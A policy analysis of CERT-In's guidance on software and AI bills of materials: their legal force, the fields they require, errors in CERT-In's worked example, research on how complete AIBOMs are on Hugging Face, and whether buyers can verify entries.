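### CERT-In's later documents

CERT-In has mentioned AIBOMs in several documents since Version 2.0. Its Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines, also from July 2025, list SBOM, QBOM and AIBOM audits among specialised audits, according to an article on the legal commentary website Mondaq. The same list contains wireless network penetration tests and blockchain audits, which only some organisations need. The main effect of listing AIBOM audits is to make them a recognised service. An organisation that commissions one may receive a written finding that its AIBOM is missing or incomplete,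 which its management would then have to explain.

CERT-In's blueprint of 25 May 2026 on AI-assisted attacks is softer. CERT-In says organisations "should" improve the visibility of their supply chains by adopting SBOMs, AIBOMs and the other inventories. It encourages them to implement the blueprint according to their own risks, so an organisation could decide that an AIBOM is not a priority. Khaitan & Co (2026) likewise tells its clients that the blueprint "advises" adoption. CERT-In also lists adherence to Version 2.0 among its suggested technical controls, but shortens the title there to "SBOM, QBOM & CBOM", omitting the AIBOM.

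The vendor guidelines of 10 June 2026 go furthest. CERT-In addresses them to all equipment manufacturers and technology providers operating in India, foreign and domestic, including software vendors and cloud services. These companies should give bills of materials for hardware, software, cryptography, AI and quantum technology to "the Indian customers including CERT-In", and update them regularly. The guidelines cover more customers than Version 2.0, so even a private retailer that buys a chatbot should now get an AIBOM.

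What CERT-In itself should receive is less certain. The phrase could mean that every vendor should send its bills of materials to the agency, which would give CERT-In a national collection of component lists. Taken literally, it covers CERT-In only as a buyer of products. The difference matters a lot to vendors worried about confidentiality, and CERT-In does not say which reading it intends.

Nearly every instruction in the vendor guidelines uses "should" or "advised", even under compulsory-sounding headings such as "Specific Obligations", "Actionable Deliverables Required" and "Compliance Verification and Enforcement". The enforcement chapter contains no penalties. It says that Indian organisations, including CERT-In, may test a vendor's products, hire independent auditors and request further documents, including "SBOM details", but it does not mention AIBOMs. The only duty that CERT-In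 ties to a statute is to report incidents within six hours.

One provision could still have legal consequences. CERT-In wants vendors' senior management to formally commit that they have put the security practices in place, and a customer could attach this commitment to its contract and hold the vendor to it. CERT-In's list of practices for the commitment includes vulnerability management and secure development but does not name bills of materials, so a customer that wants an AIBOM would need to have one added to the commitment.

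The government has since used the vendor guidelines to show that it is acting on AI threats. Jitin Prasada, minister of state for electronics and information technology, described the government's cybersecurity measures to the lower house of Parliament in July 2026, and ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026) lists the guidelines among them. Political backing may make vendors take the guidelines more seriously, but it does not change their legal status.

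On 4 November 2026 CERT-In issued guidelines for security audits of AI systems. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), organisations must classify every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, based on factors including how independently it makes decisions and how sensitive its data are. Audits should cover nine domains, including governance, data quality and explainability, and organisations must keep logs for 180 days. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that the guidelines do not relax the standards for high-risk and critical systems for smaller firms and start-ups.

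Business Standard reports that these guidelines require companies to be able to trace and independently verify training data, configurations, prompts and system changes throughout an AI system's life. This does not by itself oblige them to keep an AIBOM. An AIBOM would help with the training data but has no element for prompts, so a company would need other records as well.

The legal status of CERT-In's audit guidelines is as uncertain as that of Version 2.0. Hindustan Times reports that CERT-In does not state the legal provision under which it issued the audit guidelines, when they apply, or what happens to organisations that do not follow them. The six-hour incident reporting rule has a clearer legal basis because the Directions of April 2022 already impose it.

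## Whether the required information can be supplied and used

A supplier that agrees to provide a bill of materials still has to find the information and put it into a file that the buyer's software can read. CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on SBOM* (2025) lists 21 fields for each component, so an application with 1,000 components needs 21,000 entries. That is too many to enter by hand, so a field's usefulness depends largely on whether software can fill it in and check it.

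### Reactions from specialists

Most of the companies that have commented on the guidelines sell tools or advice for following them. FOSSA, Sonatype and CyberNX sell software for managing SBOMs, and OPSWAT sells security products. Their doubts about the guidelines are more informative than their praise, because they have a commercial interest in making the guidelines look important and manageable.

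In February 2025, when only Version 1.0 existed, Drukarev wrote for FOSSA that the guidelines were a valuable resource, with more detailed instructions than the American SBOM guidance of 2021. But Drukarev questioned whether organisations could use all 21 fields at scale. Large SBOM programmes depend on standard formats and automation, and could struggle with fields that popular formats and tools don't support. The less common fields include criticality and the executable and archive properties.

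Drukarev's workaround puts such information in CycloneDX "tags", free-text labels attached to a component. But one supplier might write "criticality: high" and another "business-critical", and the buyer's software would not treat the two as equivalent. Drukarev advises organisations new to SBOMs to start with the seven American elements, add licences and end-of-life dates, and build from there.

Sonatype's *Implement CERT-In Software Development Guidelines* matches CERT-In's clauses to features of the company's product, SBOM Manager, and raises no objection to the list of fields. Sonatype claims the product automates CERT-In's minimum requirements, but does not explain how software would work out a component's criticality or usage restrictions. OPSWAT's *CERT-In SBOM Guidelines* warns security managers of "operational, financial, and regulatory consequences". A tag can't help with the more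 basic difficulty CyberNX points to, which is that the source code, the vendor's own SBOM or an off-the-shelf product may not contain the required information.

Contributors to SPDX and CycloneDX, Indian industry bodies and academic researchers appear to have published little or nothing about the 19 elements in CERT-In's AIBOM chapter. The evidence on whether suppliers can supply the information these elements require therefore comes mostly from research on AIBOMs in general.

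### The case for a shorter list

Nine of CERT-In's 21 fields have a counterpart in the July 2026 baseline, and 12 do not:

| | Fields |
|---|---|
| In both lists | Name, version, supplier, licence, dependencies, hash, unique identifier, author, timestamp |
| Only in CERT-In's list | Description, origin, vulnerabilities, patch status, release date, end-of-life date, criticality, usage restrictions, comments, executable property, archive property, structured property |
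| Only in the 2026 baseline | Hash algorithm, author's signature, SBOM version, format name, format version, tool name, tool version, generation context |

Some of the matches are loose. CISA and its partners replaced "supplier" with "producer" because people disagreed about whether a distributor counts as a supplier. CERT-In's GovInsights example has the same problem, because a company called DataVault provides the PostgreSQL database but the table lists the PostgreSQL Global Development Group as the supplier.

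The best argument for CERT-In's longer list is that a buyer can't act on names and versions alone. A hospital that finds a flawed component in 40 systems needs to know which to repair first, whether a fix exists, and whether anyone still maintains the component. The criticality, patch status and end-of-life fields are meant to provide this information.

This argument is strongest for end-of-life dates. The developer usually knows the date, it rarely changes, and a component without support will not get fixes for new flaws. Drukarev includes the date even in the starter list. CISA also treats expired support as a serious risk, and issued a directive on unsupported network-edge devices in February 2026. Adding this field would probably make the baseline more useful.

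Criticality is harder for a supplier to complete. CERT-In defines it as the component's importance to the application, which the supplier can judge, but the hospital also needs to know how important the application is. The same database software might hold patient records in one system and canteen menus in another. The hospital would do better to record this itself in its internal SBOM.

Vulnerabilities and patch status change too often to fit well in an inventory. Drukarev puts the number of newly reported flaws at tens of thousands a year, and if SBOMs listed them, each one would force a revision for every affected product. A separate VEX statement avoids these revisions.

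If the supplier doesn't keep up with the revisions, the field becomes misleading. An entry of "None reported" from last March could reassure a buyer about a component that now has a critical flaw. One CERT-In recommendation, reprinted by Sonatype, is to update an SBOM only to add component information or correct errors, but it is unclear whether a newly discovered flaw counts as component information.

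The case for keeping vulnerability information separate from the SBOM is stronger than the case for including it, provided that the names, versions and identifiers are accurate enough for customers to match the two documents. Buyers comparing bids need to know about flaws before they sign, and CERT-In lists purchasing decisions among the purposes of an SBOM, but a dated vulnerability report delivered with the SBOM would serve that purpose just as well.

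### What automated checks would catch

The errors in CERT-In's GovInsights table show how easily those details go wrong. In the Apache Tomcat column, "Apache Software Foundation" appears twice, first as the supplier and then as the licence. This misaligns the entries from there to the comments field, where an MD5 hash has replaced the comment. The shift continues across a page break, so the mistake is in the table itself and did not come from copying text out of the PDF.

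Simple automated rules would catch the misplaced entries, the mismatched version numbers and several other errors:

| Error in CERT-In's example | What would catch it |
|---|---|
| A date as Tomcat's criticality | A rule that allows only "critical", "high", "medium" or "low" |
| "Up to date" as Tomcat's release date | A rule that requires a date |
| Two different versions for each component | A comparison of the version field with the identifier |
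| No "pkg:" at the start of the Twilio identifier | A syntax check |
| "SHA-256" hashes with 32 characters instead of 64 | A length check |
| No dependencies for Postfix or Twilio, although CERT-In calls their SBOM transitive | A scan of the software |
| PostgreSQL's server program described as "not directly executable" | An inspection of the file |

The first five checks need only the SBOM, so a supplier could run them before delivery. They can show that an entry is wrong without showing the correct value. For example, a program can detect that the SBOM lists two version numbers for Tomcat, but someone has to look at the server to find out which one is installed.

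The last two checks need the software itself. CISA and its partners suggest using tools that analyse compiled programs to find components missing from a list. These tools are not fully reliable either. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which SBOM generators often produced different results from the same input.

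CERT-In bases its identifiers on Package URL, a common format for naming software packages, but puts the word "supplier" where that format normally names a package system such as Maven or npm. A vulnerability database that uses standard Package URLs may therefore fail to recognise CERT-In's identifiers. Suppliers can avoid this by also including a standard identifier.

### How complete AIBOMs are on Hugging Face

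Three researchers at the University of Alabama published the largest study of AIBOMs so far, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, in July 2026. They collected records of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran each one through a generator from OWASP, a software security foundation. The generator writes each AIBOM in the CycloneDX format and scores it out of 100 by how many of the expected fields it contains.

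The average score was 54.3 out of 100 and the highest was 68.7. These scores are inflated by 20 points that every model received for basic items, such as the format's name and the file's serial number, which the generator writes itself. The average was only 19.5% in the category for model-card information, which covers training data, limitations and intended use.

The score also measures only whether a field has an entry. Nearly every AIBOM had a description of the model, but all except 211 of these descriptions were placeholder text, which a ministry would have accepted if it only counted completed fields.

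Eleven of CERT-In's 19 elements have at least a rough equivalent among the fields in the study:

| CERT-In element | Closest field in the study | AIBOMs with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, model version | Name, version | 100% |
| Model type | Primary purpose (rough match) | 99.99% |
| Model developer | Supplied by | 99.99% |
| Model licensing information | Licences | 73.14% |
| Data sets | Datasets | 39.35% |
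| ML models and algorithms | Hyperparameters (partial match) | 25.40% |
| Out-of-scope usage | Technical limitations (partial match) | 16.74% |
| Environmental impact | Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Model performance metrics | Metric | 0% |
| Intended usage | Intended use | 0% |

Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. The researchers measured nothing close to the other eight elements: data source, software dependencies, hardware, input, output, security requirements, vulnerabilities and attestations.

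The figure for datasets is the most worrying for CERT-In's purposes. About three in five models had no dataset entry, and an entry may be only a name, whereas CERT-In also wants versions, formats and limitations. Models that are documented in one respect tend to be documented in others. Among models that both linked to a research paper and declared a dataset, 49% had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 7% of models that did neither.

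The zeros for performance figures and intended uses are less convincing, because Hugging Face has places for both and it is hard to believe that none of 97,940 developers published either. The generator probably missed the information or put it somewhere else, and the researchers acknowledge that limits in its extraction method may have affected the results.

A smaller study from October 2026 supports this explanation. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) examined 26 models that can write code, from 10 publishers. For one of them, OLMo 2 7B, the OWASP generator recorded the link to the technical paper but did not read the paper, so it reported energy consumption as missing. The paper gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours for the main training run.

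Xu and colleagues then used a language model to score each model's documentation on 20 ethical and environmental topics, and had people check a sample of the results. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 for the model cards alone and 2.82 with linked papers and other documents included. A supplier who reads those linked documents could therefore fill in many entries that an automatic tool leaves blank. Some information was missing everywhere, though, especially about the pay and conditions of the people who worked on the data.

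Following links can also introduce new errors. A single paper often covers several sizes or releases of a model, and Xu and colleagues found evidence attached to the wrong version. A supplier could copy a small model's energy figure into the AIBOM of a large one, and the entry would look complete and well sourced.

These results don't show how complete the AIBOMs for systems sold to the Indian government are or could be. The Alabama researchers studied single models, 84% of them for text generation, rather than whole products, and their sample included no private or company-hosted models. A government supplier can ask a developer for missing details and write entries by hand, so its AIBOM might be more complete than the generator's. It might also be less complete if the supplier uses a commercial model whose developer publishes less than a typical project on Hugging Face. The study does suggest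 that a supplier who uses a public model and relies only on an automatic tool to document it will fall well short of CERT-In's list.

### What the formats can record

Drukarev's worry about unsupported fields applies less to AIBOMs, because both standard formats now have fields for AI. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that CycloneDX added them in June 2023. SPDX followed with version 3.0 in April 2024. CERT-In recommends both formats but does not specify a version, so a supplier could follow the recommendation by using an older version that has no proper field for training data. A careful buyer would ask for at least CycloneDX 1.5 or SPDX 3.0.

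SPDX 3.0 can record much of what CERT-In asks for and some things CERT-In omits. It has fields for how developers collected and prepared a dataset and whether the dataset contains sensitive personal information. It also records separately the energy used to train, fine-tune and run a model, which CERT-In combines in one vague element.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* reports that the SPDX working group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. The group made only five of the AI fields and six of the dataset fields compulsory, choosing those that real projects were most likely to have. CERT-In, by contrast, calls all 19 of its elements minimum elements. Its list is more demanding, but suppliers may give vague entries where the SPDX group would let them leave a field empty.

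The working group describes a trial at a large multinational software company between June and September 2024. Staff found that an AIBOM in the new format could hold everything on their internal ethics and legal checklists. But when they tried to produce AIBOMs automatically for other developers' models, they could fill only 40% of the fields. People would have to find the information for the other 60% or leave it out. The 40% figure is more credible because the SPDX contributors who reported the trial had an interest in its success.

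### Whether a buyer can verify an entry

A complete AIBOM can still be wrong, even with a valid signature. CISA and its partners point out that accuracy and completeness need separate checks. In the earlier pension chatbot example, some of these checks would be straightforward. The ministry could scan the software for libraries, compare the model file's hash with the supplier's, and rerun the supplier's test questions to see whether it gets the same accuracy.

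Training data is much harder to check once the model is finished, because the model does not contain a list of the documents used to train it. The ministry can't tell from the file whether the supplier used 40,000 helpline records or 60,000. Reliable evidence has to come from records made during training. The Alabama researchers describe one tool, AIBoMGen, that produces a signed AIBOM during training, with hashes of the files involved. The AIBOM would show which dataset the developer used, but not whether the developer had the right to use it.

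Radanliev and colleagues tested a similar idea for models in use. They extended CycloneDX with fields for hashes of the model file, the software container it runs in, and its results. Software agents recorded which libraries and model the system actually loaded, and looked up known flaws in public databases. The test used a model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulated secure research environment. The researchers report that 96.2% of the system's matches between flaws and components were correct, and that the work needed 63% less manual oversight.

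These results are promising for software dependencies, model versions and known flaws, which cover much of an AIBOM's security purpose. They are less informative about the rest of CERT-In's list. The training data entry in this system is still a reference that someone supplies, and a simulated setting is easier to monitor than a ministry's collection of products from different vendors.

This monitoring also requires access to the system. If the supplier's chatbot sends its questions to a commercial model over the internet, neither the supplier nor the ministry has a model file to hash, and the model's operator could replace it without changing its name. The ministry could ask a fixed set of questions every month to look for changes in behaviour, but it would have to rely on the operator's statements about the training data.
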